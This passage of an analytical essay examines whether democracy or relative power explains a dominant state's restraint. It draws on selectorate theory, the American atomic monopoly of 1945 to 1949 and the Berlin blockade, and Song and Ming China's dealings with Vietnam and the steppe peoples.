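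Domestic checks may also depend on danger from abroad. Ikenberry and colleagues describe a common view that the Cold War had a "double disciplining effect" on the United States. On this view, the Soviet threat led the public and interest groups to defer to the government on foreign policy, and it forced the government to be cautious. Without a comparable rival, interest groups might capture parts of foreign policy, or leaders might exploit vague fears to win support for their own plans. They report that Snyder and colleagues find that the Bush administration used this freedom to pursue a riskier policy than it could have during the Cold War. A democracy's checks on the use of force abroad can therefore weaken even if its constitution stays the same.

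Some theorists think democratic institutions prevent wars by revealing information. Open debate makes it harder for a government to bluff, and in Fearon's theory, bluffing is one of the main causes of war. If democratic institutions work this way, they do little to protect a very weak country. It would still have to give in, though a clearer threat might persuade it to do so without a fight.

A fall in the cost of war most directly weakens the effect of public sensitivity to that cost. In the earlier bargaining example, the weaker side could keep up to 55% of the prize against a government that felt the full cost of war, but only 45% against a ruler who felt a third of it. If the stronger side's chance of winning were 99% and the full cost only 1% of the prize, the difference between regimes would shrink from ten percentage points to less than one. The weaker side could then keep up to 2%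 against the government and 1.3% against the ruler.

Voters may also underestimate the costs of a war. Snyder and colleagues argue in the 2009 version of *Free hand abroad* that the immediate costs and risks of war are more likely to look manageable to a dominant power. The remaining costs tend to be indirect and delayed, so politicians can dispute their size. Voters could still refuse to support a war because it would harm foreigners, even if they expected it to cost them little, but this only helps if enough voters object for that reason.

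### Leaders who need broad support

Selectorate theory explains the democratic peace without assuming that democracies have better values. It starts from a ruler's winning coalition, the people whose support keeps the ruler in office. *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) argues that leaders with larger winning coalitions depend more on successful policy to stay in office.

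Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on keeping supporters loyal. If the ruler depends on 1,000 generals and officials, each can get $1 million, which may be enough to keep them loyal even after a lost war. Ten million voters would get only $100 each, so they will judge their leader mainly by results that affect everyone, such as victory or defeat.

The theory of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predicts that democratic leaders choose their targets more carefully than autocrats do and, once at war, put more extra resources into winning. In their account, democrats start only wars they expect to win, because defeat is more likely to remove them from office than it is to remove autocrats. Two democracies leave each other alone because each would be a difficult opponent, and that reason doesn't apply to a weak country.

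A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows what happens as the odds improve. Suppose winning a war is worth 20 to a leader and losing office costs 100. Defeat would remove a democratic leader 80% of the time and an autocrat 20% of the time. If p is the chance of victory, war is worth

20p − 80(1 − p) to the democrat

20p − 20(1 − p) to the autocrat

The democrat should therefore fight only if the chance of victory is above 80%, while the autocrat needs just over 50%. At 70%, war is worth −10 to the democrat and 8 to the autocrat, so only the autocrat attacks. At 99%, it is worth 19.0 to the democrat and 19.6 to the autocrat, so both attack. On this theory, a country that could put up a serious fight is safer with a democratic neighbour than an autocratic one, but a nearly helpless country has little reason to prefer either.

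The two leaders might still want different things from victory. Captured mines could make 1,000 supporters rich but would add little to the income of 10 million voters. A ruler with a small coalition therefore has more to gain from plunder, while an elected leader may prefer something that benefits everyone, such as the removal of a foreign threat. By this reasoning, an autocracy would be more likely to extract wealth but no more likely to force disarmament. The conquered people are outside the winning coalition under either system, as the Congolese were when Leopold II, a constitutional monarch in Belgium, ruled them as he liked.

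### Whether a democracy can tie its own hands

Even if voters and legislators don't restrain a dominant democracy, it could try to restrain itself through international institutions, as Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001). A state that has just won a major war could dominate the others, but it would have to keep enforcing its will as its lead declined. It can instead accept limits on its power in return for willing cooperation and an order that may outlast its lead. Weaker states accept because the institutions give them a say and make it harder for the leading state to dominate or abandon them. A democracy can make this bargain more credibly because foreigners can follow its debates, lobby its officials and see policy changes coming. Ikenberry's chapter in *America Unrivaled* (2002) also links democracy and institutions to American restraint.

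The argument is an answer to the commitment problem. In the earlier example, a state heading for near-total dominance could credibly promise its rival only 0.2 out of a future benefit worth 10. If breaking its promise also lost it cooperation worth 4, taking all it could would gain it only 5.8 instead of 9.8, so it could credibly promise up to 4.2. That promise is worth 3.78 today, and this year's benefit brings the whole offer to 4.78. The rival needs at least 3.5 to keep the peace, so it would accept.

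The bargain works only if the penalty for breaking it stays large as the state's lead grows. A state loses a great deal by breaking its promises when it needs foreign markets, bases and goodwill, but much less when it could take those things by force or do without them. Randall Schweller, a realist critic of Ikenberry, argues that institutions reflect the power of the strongest states and cannot make those states act against their interests. Waltz makes the same argument about NATO, which in his view survived the end of the Soviet Union mainly because the United States wanted it to.

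The decades after 1945 are hard to use as evidence for either side, because the United States needed allies against the Soviet Union. It could have accepted limits on its power for that reason even if institutions did not constrain it. The dispute over the International Criminal Court came after the Soviet collapse. Ikenberry and colleagues describe it as an attempt by weaker states to constrain the United States, which tried to avoid those constraints. Jervis thinks a dominant state has a lasting reason to refuse equal rules, because it expects to use force more often than any other state and cannot foresee every occasion, so it would be exposed to prosecution more often. That reason would apply equally to dominant autocracies and democracies.

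Even without binding rules, a dominant state may find force a clumsy way to get what it wants. Good Authority's *Unipolarity is what states make of it* summarises an article in which the political scientist Martha Finnemore develops this argument. A state that wants others to accept its leadership has to make its power legitimate, which means sharing some of it. It can gain some freedom by praising rules while breaking them, but others eventually notice. Finnemore would expect a world dominated by a state like modern Sweden to differ greatly from one dominated by a state like Nazi Germany. Her argument applies best to a state that wants cooperation, since a conqueror that wants only land or minerals needs approval less.

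Brooks and Wohlforth originally expected to find strong limits of this kind. They recall in the preface to *World Out of Balance* that they began, but never completed, a paper meant to show that theories of institutions and norms identified powerful outside constraints on American security policy. Legro describes their book as demonstrating that scholars had overstated the constraints the international system places on the United States.

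An open political system can also change, so foreigners can trust an open democracy to keep its promises only as long as they expect it to stay open. Toft notes in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* that Ikenberry's later work is more nuanced and allows for weaknesses inside the liberal order.

### What a past record can reveal

A state's past conduct could predict its future conduct even if its political system did not. Armies train officers and buy weapons for the wars they expect to fight. Ministries keep using routines that have worked before, and schools teach each generation what the nation stands for and which territory belongs to it. These practices can outlast a change of government, and arguments about a distinctive Chinese strategic culture rest on such continuities. If a state gained a decisive advantage quickly, the practices would have little time to change.

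Territorial claims may last especially long. An opinion article, International Policy Digest's *A Democratic China and Russia Would be More of a Challenge*, argues that an elected Chinese president would still regard Taiwan as part of China. It adds that South Korea and Japan, both stable democracies, still have a territorial dispute. The prediction about China is untested, but South Korea and Japan show that such claims can survive under democratic governments. If claims usually persist, a state's history would be a better guide than its constitution to which territory it will demand, though neither would predict whether it will use force to get it.

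Two studies of reputation cast doubt on how well a state's past actions predict its later ones. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), argues that people tend to explain another state's behaviour by its character when they dislike what it does and by its circumstances when they welcome it, so the same act can give a state different reputations with different observers. He also thinks a state that stood firm in one crisis may not do so in the next, because the circumstances will differ. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), argues that leaders in a crisis judge an opponent's threats by its present power and interests and pay little attention to whether it carried out earlier threats.

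Both authors write about resolve, meaning a state's willingness to risk a fight, and largely about how others judge it. Restraint towards weak neighbours is different from resolve, and a state's record of it might be useful evidence even if leaders ignore it. But Mercer's point about circumstances applies even more strongly to restraint, because becoming dominant changes a state's circumstances more than moving from one crisis to another does.

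A state's record under constraint can make it seem more or less aggressive than it would be without that constraint. The three states in the table above all hold back when seizing the resource costs 100, so their records would not show which of them would seize it if the cost fell to 10. A state that acted violently out of fear of a rival may be less aggressive once that rival is gone.

A state may behave consistently for a long time more because of the enemies it faces than because of its own character. Waltz argues that American policy was steady during the Cold War because the Soviet threat was steady, and he expects policy to become capricious when there is no threat. If he is right, a state's character matters most when nobody constrains it, but its earlier conduct under constraint is a poor guide to that character.

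The remaining evidence comes from times when a state was already free to do as it liked, such as American dealings with Central America. Even this evidence is an imperfect guide, because a state may want different things from a small neighbour than from a defeated great power.

How a state behaves while dominant can also be a poor guide to what it does later. By September 2001 the United States had been the only superpower for about ten years and, according to Jervis, had used its position mainly to preserve the existing order. Someone relying on that record would not have predicted the turn to preventive war that followed.

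## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. No other period comes closer to a decisive strategic advantage. The United States neither attacked the Soviet Union, its main rival, nor forced it to disarm. This counts as restraint, and as evidence that a democracy can be trusted with such an advantage, only if the monopoly allowed the United States to do otherwise.

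### How large the lead was

In *Tempting Fate*, Avey (2019) asks why countries without nuclear weapons so often defy countries that have them. His chapter on this period, *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, lists the American arsenal year by year.

| Year | Warheads | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
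| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

These bombs were weak by later standards. The historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, puts the yield of one American test in 1954 at 15 megatons, more than three times that of the whole 1949 arsenal.

The United States would have had trouble delivering its atomic bombs. From 1946 to mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 of its bombers could carry one, though *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) counts 22 in 1947. These bombers could not reach Soviet targets from American soil, so the United States needed allies willing to lend it airfields. In 1948 a crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble a single bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit its target. In half of the 303 runs, the bomb would have landed more than 10,100 feet from the target, too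 far for a Hiroshima-type weapon to be effective.

Finding the targets was another problem. According to Battle, the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949 and relied heavily on interviews with former soldiers who had fought there. Crews would have flown with old and often inaccurate photographs. Secrecy at home also made planning harder. The officers who drew up Broiler, a 1947 war plan, assumed they would have at least 100 bombs, but the stockpile held barely fifty in June 1948.

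Meanwhile, the Soviet army could threaten Western Europe. Avey cites estimates that it had 175 divisions, about 30 to 35 of them in Eastern Europe outside the Soviet Union, and could grow to 320 within thirty days of mobilisation. In March 1949 the British thought the Western powers could muster only ten divisions and a few brigades against an attack. American intelligence rated a Soviet division at only half to two-thirds the fighting power of an American one, and some estimates exaggerated what the Red Army could do. American officials still expected it to overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months.

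In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed a plan for an atomic offensive against seventy Soviet urban areas over about thirty days. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) assumed that every bomb would reach its target, which LeMay's exercise gave good reason to doubt. Even so, it predicted that the Soviet Union would lose only 30 to 40% of its industrial capacity, and not permanently. It estimated that as many as 2.7 million people might die, with another 4 million casualties.

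The committee did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender. It thought most Soviet people would become angrier at the United States and more willing to fight. Soviet troops could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would slow them later. The officers nevertheless favoured using the bomb early in any war, because nothing else could seriously damage Soviet war production so fast.

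The monopoly was much less than a decisive strategic advantage. Holloway describes an emergency war plan, approved in December 1949, in which planners assumed that the Western allies would lose continental Europe at the start and fight their way back from Britain and North Africa, much as they had in the Second World War. At best the United States could expect to win after enormous losses, many of them suffered by its allies. The period is a closer analogue in that American leaders knew their lead was temporary. According to the theory of preventive war, the temptation to attack is strongest in that situation.

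### What the United States did with its lead

The monopoly began in August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in the only wartime use of atomic bombs. Holloway thinks President Harry Truman mainly wanted to make Japan surrender, but also expected the bomb to help him deal with Stalin. Democratic institutions did not stop a government at war from using the bomb on cities, and voters could hardly have objected beforehand because they did not know it existed.

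The bomb proved less useful in diplomacy. When the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviets kept stalling. Molotov took a hard line anyway. According to Holloway, Stalin had decided on a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" because he feared that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure. In the simple bargaining model, the weaker side gives way, but that model covers a single bargain, and Stalin expected many more.

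The Soviet Union did back down in several places. Truman refused it an occupation zone in Japan, and the Soviet military then forbade its ships and planes to go near the island of Hokkaido. In 1946 the Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Iran, two months late, and dropped a demand for control of the Turkish Straits. It is hard to know how much the bomb had to do with this, since Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war with his former allies. In each case he gave up something he wanted but did not already hold firmly. The United States did not get him out of Eastern Europe. Statistical studies disagree about how much nuclear superiority helps a state extract concessions, and this case fits the view that it is better at preventing an opponent's gains than at reversing them.

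The most ambitious American proposal was the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or control every dangerous atomic activity and inspect all countries, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first, and the negotiations failed.

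The plan can look like an unusually generous offer from a dominant state or like an attempt to prolong its lead. Accepting it would have required the Soviets to stop their own programme and open their territory while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviets would then have depended on an American promise to disarm, which is another case of the commitment problem. But if the Americans had disarmed first, they would have had to trust the Soviets not to build a bomb in secret. Each side's position made sense given its fears, so we can learn little from the plan about whether the United States would have given up its advantage if that had required a sacrifice.

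American officials were capable of making such offers for effect. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council policy paper that Truman received in April 1950, set conditions for atomic control that would have required a change in the Soviet system. Its drafters expected Moscow to refuse, and wrote that any offer of a general settlement could for some time be "only a tactic". They wrote this four years after Baruch's proposal, when relations were much worse, so it doesn't prove that the earlier offer was insincere.

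### The Berlin blockade

The hardest test of the monopoly came in Germany. In June 1948 the Western allies agreed to create a West German state and announced a new currency for their occupation zones. Stalin saw this as a threat to Soviet security. By 24 June Soviet forces had cut the road, rail and river links between western Germany and the Western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. Stalin hoped that the allies would either reopen negotiations over Germany's future or leave the city. The Soviet Union was challenging the only state with atomic bombs, although it was perhaps only a year or two from having its own.

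The United States and Britain supplied West Berlin by air. In July 1948 Washington also announced that it was sending sixty B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima, but these could not carry atomic weapons, and Avey thinks the Soviets probably knew it. Dingman (1988), in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*, adds that Truman refused to give the military custody of the bombs and avoided negotiating tactics that would have left Moscow no dignified way out. American officials doubted at the time that the bombers had helped much, but they later came to remember the episode as a successful use of atomic strength.

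Stalin lifted the Berlin blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the creation of West Germany. This was a large political victory for the United States, but the Americans won it by keeping what they had and reorganising the part of Germany that they and their allies already occupied. They did not use the bomb to take anything from the Soviet Union.

Stalin was also careful not to push the Western powers too far during the Berlin blockade. His forces didn't jam the radars that guided the airlift, and Soviet officials kept working with Western ones at the centre managing air traffic into Berlin. Food and coal still reached the Western sectors from the Soviet zone. Avey cites this restraint to support his argument that a country without nuclear weapons can defy one that has them if it keeps the threat it poses small enough that a nuclear strike would do the nuclear state more harm than good.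 He argues that the stronger the country's conventional forces are, the more careful it has to be. He counts sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, compared with nineteen between non-nuclear states.

Avey admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed an American nuclear response when they made their decisions about Berlin. He relies instead on the better evidence that they feared the bomb in general. Stalin publicly dismissed atomic weapons as a way to frighten people with weak nerves, but in private he called the bomb powerful and ordered a crash programme to build one. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko recalled that the General Staff worried about what even ten or fifteen bombs could do to the country's main cities. If Avey is right, Stalin deserves some of the credit for American restraint, because he never forced Truman to choose between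 using the bomb and accepting a major defeat.

### The case for attacking first

Some people thought the United States should use its lead while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces a more military argument through the reports and lectures of American officers. They believed that bombers would usually reach their targets. If no defence could stop an atomic attack, they reasoned, the safest course was to destroy the enemy's bombers and factories before it could launch one.

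General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, argued that an enemy that built a force meant to destroy the United States had already committed an act of war, so attacking that force was self-defence. The idea reached Truman. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini reported that the country needed to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked these passages for the president and told him the choice was political. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal sent a covering letter about a law that would redefine aggression and make it the president's duty to order atomic retaliation to prevent an attack.

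The proposal shows how a democracy with a rule against starting wars might come to start one. Americans could have continued to reject aggression while redefining it to include a rival's preparations, so that an American attack would have counted as a response. Truman did not adopt the proposal, and he later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

The most public calls for war came after the monopoly ended. In August 1950, with American troops fighting in Korea, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews said that the United States should be willing to pay even "the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace." The administration disowned the speech. Anderson then recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force, General Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his post. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"*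 that such thinking was surprisingly common among officials in these years and lasted well into the 1950s. Bernard Brodie, a leading nuclear strategist, remembered the supporters of preventive war as a small but earnest minority.

Calls for preventive war were loudest after the Soviets tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, even though the Soviets could not have answered an earlier attack with atomic bombs. Opportunity alone therefore does not explain the calls. The test made the danger easier to see. The National Security Council cited intelligence estimates of 10 to 20 Soviet bombs in mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954. The expected loss from waiting had risen, although attacking had also become more dangerous.

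NSC 68 considered deliberately starting a war with the Soviet Union and rejected the idea. The first reason was that it would probably fail. An atomic attack would be powerful, but the Soviet government would not surrender and could still use its forces to dominate most or all of Eurasia. A long war would then ruin Western Europe, the region the United States most wanted to protect.

The drafters added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. They thought the public would probably rally behind the war, but that the responsibility for starting it would be "morally corrosive". People abroad would be even more likely to think the war unjust, which would make it hard to build a stable order afterwards. The drafters concluded that these considerations ruled out an attack unless a Soviet one was under way or imminent, in which case the United States should try to strike first.

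### Which explanation fits

A shortage of bombs alone cannot explain American restraint. If it could, policy should have become more aggressive as the shortage eased. By June 1950, according to Dingman, the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to drop them on Soviet targets, yet Truman still did not turn to preventive war. By then, however, the Soviet Union had begun to build its own arsenal.

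The shortage of military strength was also partly a choice. In 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion for the coming budget, but Truman requested only $14.24 billion from Congress. According to Battle, Truman feared that appearing to rearm would provoke a war. A government set on exploiting its lead would have had good reason to spend more on bombers, bases and intelligence. A lack of military means can explain why the United States did not attack in 1947, but it does not explain well why the government made so little effort to acquire them.

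The prospect of heavy losses in a war fits the evidence better. It explains why American leaders held back even as the arsenal grew, since each new bomb did little to protect Western Europe from the Soviet army. It also fits the theory. If a war would have destroyed 40% of what the two sides were contesting (an invented figure), it would have been justified under Powell's condition only if waiting was going to lower America's chance of winning by more than 67 percentage points. A government concerned only with its strategic position could have decided against war based on the Harmon committee's findings.

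The drawbacks of carrying out a threat may also explain why the United States avoided explicit threats, since one it did not want to carry out might have failed. But NSC 68 states only that the country was "not prepared to threaten" the use of its atomic superiority to coerce the Soviet Union, which could have reflected a fear of war, a fear of being caught bluffing, or a belief that such threats were wrong.

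Public opinion had a narrower effect. NSC 68 predicted that many Americans would object to a surprise attack, but that objection was to starting a war. Dingman thinks most politicians, and probably most of the public, believed that atomic superiority ought to be usable somehow. In July 1950 military officers expected Congress and the public to demand the use of atomic weapons if the situation in Korea became desperate. Voters might therefore have punished a president for attacking without provocation, but also for refusing to use the bomb in a losing war.

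Institutions kept the decision on preventive war in civilian hands. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, held the bombs, the Joint Chiefs left the question to Truman, and Vandenberg dismissed a general who publicly contradicted official policy. These controls would have restrained a military that wanted war more than the president did, but not a president who wanted war himself. An autocrat can also dismiss generals and keep bombs away from them, so civilian control is weak evidence that democracy explains American restraint.

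Moral revulsion could mean an objection to the bomb or to starting a war, and the evidence for each is different. Truman disliked the bomb, but Forrestal recalled him saying that he would use it again if necessary, though he prayed he would never have to. In September 1948 he approved a policy that the country must be ready to use atomic weapons promptly and effectively. The Broiler plan had assigned 34 bombs to 24 cities, including seven bombs for Moscow. Some Air Force leaders had moral objections to bombing cities, but Gentile found that the planners regarded civilian suffering as a bonus. If the Soviets had started a war, revulsion would probably not have stopped the United States from using the bomb.

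Nina Tannenwald's work on the "nuclear taboo" helps explain why these years differed from later ones. She argues that fear of retaliation cannot explain every time the United States refrained from using nuclear weapons, and that a belief that their use was wrong developed gradually after 1945. On her account, this belief was still weak during the monopoly. By March 1953 it was strong enough to annoy President Dwight Eisenhower, who told his advisers that the "tabu" surrounding atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. His complaint is better evidence of the belief than a statement of principle would be, because he had no wish to exaggerate a constraint he was trying to remove.

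That constraint came from Soviet pressure and the need for allies as well as from American values. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, blamed the Soviets for it because they had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others. Avey describes a Soviet campaign, begun in 1946, to embarrass the United States out of using its advantage. American leaders had reason to care because they needed allies, and allied governments strongly opposed using the bomb in Korea. An autocracy that depended on foreign bases might have had the same concern.

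It is hard to tell whether moral objections alone would have stopped the United States from starting a war. NSC 68 opposed starting one on both moral and practical grounds and treated the moral and political objections as sufficient, but its drafters had already argued that an attack would fail. To know, we would need a moment when the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union with little loss and knew it, and no such moment came during the monopoly.

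The Korean War comes somewhat closer, since neither North Korea nor China could strike back with atomic weapons. But the Pentagon and the State Department found few good targets for the bomb, and attacking China risked a wider war with the Soviet Union, which by then had a few bombs of its own. Truman did not seriously consider using the bomb, while Eisenhower was more willing to. Both men led the same democracy and had a nuclear advantage, although the war had changed by the time Eisenhower took office. The comparison suggests that a leader's own views can matter even when there are already strategic reasons for restraint.

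The United States may also have sought no Soviet territory because it was satisfied with what it had. But satisfaction does not explain why it avoided coercion in general, because by 1950 its officials wanted the Soviet Union to withdraw from Eastern Europe and eventually to change its political system. NSC 68 recommended covert operations to encourage unrest in the countries under Soviet control. U.S. officials were, however, willing to pursue these aims slowly.

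The United States also became more active abroad as it grew more powerful. Holloway thinks the bomb gave American leaders the confidence to make security commitments, above all the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, which bound them to defend Western Europe. This supports the claim that a change in power changes behaviour. But the United States was mostly protecting countries that wanted protection, and a theory that predicts only greater activity would not have helped those countries know what to expect.

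### One holder and no comparison

What the United States stood to lose in a war is enough to explain why it did not start one, so the monopoly is weak evidence both for and against the idea that democracy restrains states. Democracy may also have been enough to prevent a war by itself, but the case does not show what the United States would have done if it had had little to lose.

Gavin, in *Beyond Deterrence*, describes a related difficulty. The history of nuclear policy is largely about a war that did not happen, and scholars cannot directly observe why it didn't. They have to infer the reasons from crises, deployments and documents. Officials do not always write down what persuaded them, and a president who never came close to ordering an attack had little need to explain why.

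The monopoly also had only one holder. To learn whether regime type mattered, we would need to know what Stalin would have done with the same advantage, and we can't. His treatment of Eastern Europe, where he had overwhelming power and did not answer to voters, suggests that he would have been harsher to weak countries than the United States was. His caution over Hokkaido, Turkey and Berlin suggests that he would not have taken large risks, but he showed that caution when only the United States had the bomb, so it is weak evidence of how he would have behaved with a monopoly of his own.

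Even knowing how Stalin would have used an atomic monopoly might not show how much his political system mattered, because the United States and the Soviet Union were in different positions. Stalin would have had both the bomb and the strongest army in Europe, where Truman's army was weak. Without a long-range air force, Stalin would have struggled to reach American cities, but Western Europe would have had almost no protection. If he had conquered it, the reason might have been his political system, or that he, unlike Truman, could have done so without losing much.

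## China and the United States before and after they became dominant

We can compare how China and the United States each behaved at different levels of power, although we can't know what Stalin would have done with an atomic monopoly. Each country has dealt with some neighbours as an equal or weaker party, and with others, or the same ones later, as by far the stronger. Much of each country's political tradition stayed the same as its power changed. From the Song dynasty (960–1279) to the Qing (1644–1911), emperors governed China through officials trained in Confucian teaching, and the United States has kept the same constitution since 1789.

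If a state's power relative to others determines how it treats them, its demands should grow soon after it becomes stronger and shrink soon after it becomes weaker. A new ruler or constitutional rule should make little difference while its power stays the same. A long delay, or a sharp change in its demands without a shift in power, would count against the claim.

Both countries changed in ways besides becoming dominant. The Qing emperors were Manchus whose forebears had conquered China from the north-east, and by the 1830s the United States let most white men vote, which it had not done in 1789. Comparing how a state treats two neighbours in the same period avoids this problem, because its ruler and institutions are the same in both cases.

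### The Song, weak in the north and stronger in the south

Confucian officials ranked China above every other country, but the Song emperors could not enforce that ranking on their northern neighbours. Until 1125 the Song bordered the Liao, an empire of the Khitans, a people from the northern steppe. The two states were about equally strong and treated each other as formal equals. From 1127 the Song faced the stronger Jin and became their vassal. The political scientist Yuan-kang Wang concludes in *Explaining the Tribute System* (2016) that rank among East Asian states depended mainly on power, and that Confucian norms governed their relations only when power backed those norms.

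Dai Viet, a smaller kingdom in what is now northern Vietnam, lay to the south. Hui (2017) recounts in *East Asia’s Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective* that the Song invaded it in 981 and again in 1077, the second time after Dai Viet sacked the Chinese city of Nanning. Both invasions failed, and the two countries agreed on a boundary in 1078. In 1174, while the Jin dominated the north, the Song emperor formally accepted Dai Viet as a tributary. A tributary sent envoys and gifts and acknowledged the emperor as its superior, but governed itself. Because the same Song court accepted a low rank in the north and claimed a high one in the south, its beliefs and institutions cannot explain the difference.

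Relative power does less to explain why the Song went to war when they did. *Harmony and War*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of Wang's 2011 book of the same name, argues that China's strength did not make three Song emperors go to war, although China was stronger than its enemy each time. It cites motives that Wang himself reports. The first Song emperor had been a soldier, which made war seem more sensible to him. The second needed to consolidate support at home, and a later one, Ningzong, was eager to prove himself an able leader.

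The tribute system may itself have caused some of the fighting. A reviewer for the USC US-China Institute notes that it offered no way to recognise a change in two countries' relative power except war, after which they could exchange envoys on new terms. The reviewer considers this the main reason for the many wars of the Song period.

### The Ming conquest of Vietnam

The Ming dynasty took power in 1368 and soon had no equal in the region. Its founder, Hongwu, left his successors a list of fifteen countries not to invade, including Vietnam, Korea and Japan. He died in 1398, and by 1407 his son, the emperor Yongle, had invaded and annexed Vietnam.

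*War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) describes how this happened. In 1400 a Vietnamese official, Hồ Quý Ly, overthrew the Trần family, which China recognised as the country's rulers. A member of the family asked China for help, and Yongle sent an envoy with some troops to put a Trần back on the throne. Vietnamese forces ambushed the party just across the border and wiped it out. Enraged, Yongle sent an army of 215,000.

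China's strength made the conquest possible, but China had also been strong under Hongwu, who did not attempt it. The provocation and the emperor had since changed. Yongle had taken the throne from his nephew in a civil war, and he later led five campaigns into Mongolia in person. An observer in 1398 could have concluded from China's power that it was able to attack Vietnam, and from Hongwu's instructions that it wouldn't, but neither gave much reason to expect a war within ten years.

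The Ming won the war, but the Vietnamese rebelled repeatedly. One rebel, Lê Lợi, was badly defeated in 1422 and sued for peace, but in 1427 he beat a Ming force of 100,000 at the Chi Lăng pass. The Ming court then withdrew its remaining troops. Lê Lợi promptly offered to pay tribute, and the Ming recognised him as king in 1431.

A simple bargaining model stops when the war is won, but a conqueror also has to hold what it takes. Let v be the yearly benefit of ruling a country, g the yearly cost of garrisons and administration, and t the yearly benefit of leaving the country independent as a cooperative tributary. Ruling it is better only if

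v − g > t

Suppose the Ming gained 5 a year from ruling Vietnam and lost 8 a year holding it. They would have had a net loss of 3 a year even if they had lost nothing in the invasion. A greater battlefield advantage would have changed the decision only if it also made the Vietnamese easier to govern.

According to Hui, this defeat changed Chinese policy for centuries. Earlier dynasties had lost Vietnam only when they were at their weakest, so their successors still considered it theirs, but the Ming lost it at the height of their power and stopped regarding it as a province to recover. China's conduct changed without a matching fall in its power, because the court had learned how heavy the losses from conquest would be. The prospect of those losses is a strategic incentive that comparing the size of the two armies would not reveal.

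China still used threats. By the 1530s the Lê and Mạc families both claimed to rule Vietnam, and in 1540 the Ming assembled 100,000 men on the border to punish the Mạc. The Mạc leader and forty of his officials crawled across the border bareheaded to submit and gave up a small piece of territory, and the army went home. A list of wars would leave this out, as it would the American landing in the Dominican Republic, although the stronger state got what it demanded.

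### The long peace and the people outside it

In *East Asia before the West*, Kang finds only two large-scale conflicts between China and its main neighbours, Korea, Vietnam and Japan, from 1368 to 1841. These were the Ming conquest of Vietnam and Japan's invasion of Korea in the 1590s, in which China fought on Korea's side. Kang credits the tribute system with this peace. Smaller countries acknowledged China's superior rank, and in return China recognised their rulers and left them to govern as they liked.

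Kang and colleagues coded every violent incident between 1365 and 1789 in a set of Vietnamese court annals. More than two-thirds of the 279 incidents were internal, such as revolts and struggles for the throne. Vietnam did little to fortify its northern border, and it sent China 74 tribute missions under the Ming alone. The researchers looked for but found no debate at court suggesting that China wanted to conquer Vietnam again but thought it too difficult. They conclude that both sides accepted the hierarchy as legitimate.

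Hui attributes the peace to Vietnamese and Korean resistance. Chinese dynasties had attacked both countries many times before 1368. The Sui invaded Koguryo, a kingdom in northern Korea and southern Manchuria, between 598 and 614, and the burden of these campaigns helped set off the rebellions that ended the dynasty. In Hui's view, each dynasty left its neighbours alone once it had learned how hard they were to conquer.

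The evidence does not settle the dispute. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test whether hierarchy causes peace, because China and Vietnam were in a hierarchic relationship for the whole period. A relationship that never changed can't explain why China attacked in 1407 and not in 1507. The absence of debate at the Ming court about conquering Vietnam is also ambiguous. Officials may have thought conquest was wrong, or they may all have known that it had already failed. Hui's account explains the timing better, but it holds only if the lesson of one defeat lasted for more than three centuries.

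The long peace was limited to the four settled states. Writing for Rorotoko, Kang himself describes endemic conflict between them and the nomadic peoples along a vast frontier. The Dzungars, a Mongol people who ruled much of what is now Xinjiang, suffered most from it. They had fought the Qing on and off since 1690. In the 1750s a succession struggle divided them, and Qing armies conquered them in 1755. Some of them then rebelled, and the Qianlong emperor ordered their destruction. Massacre, smallpox and flight destroyed them as a people within a few years.

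Qianlong had seen the Dzungars submit and then rebel in the same year, and he did not believe another submission would last. His reasoning was a brutal version of the commitment problem, in which the weaker side cannot credibly promise to stay weak. But he could have chosen garrisons and resettlement instead, so fear doesn't explain the scale of the killing.

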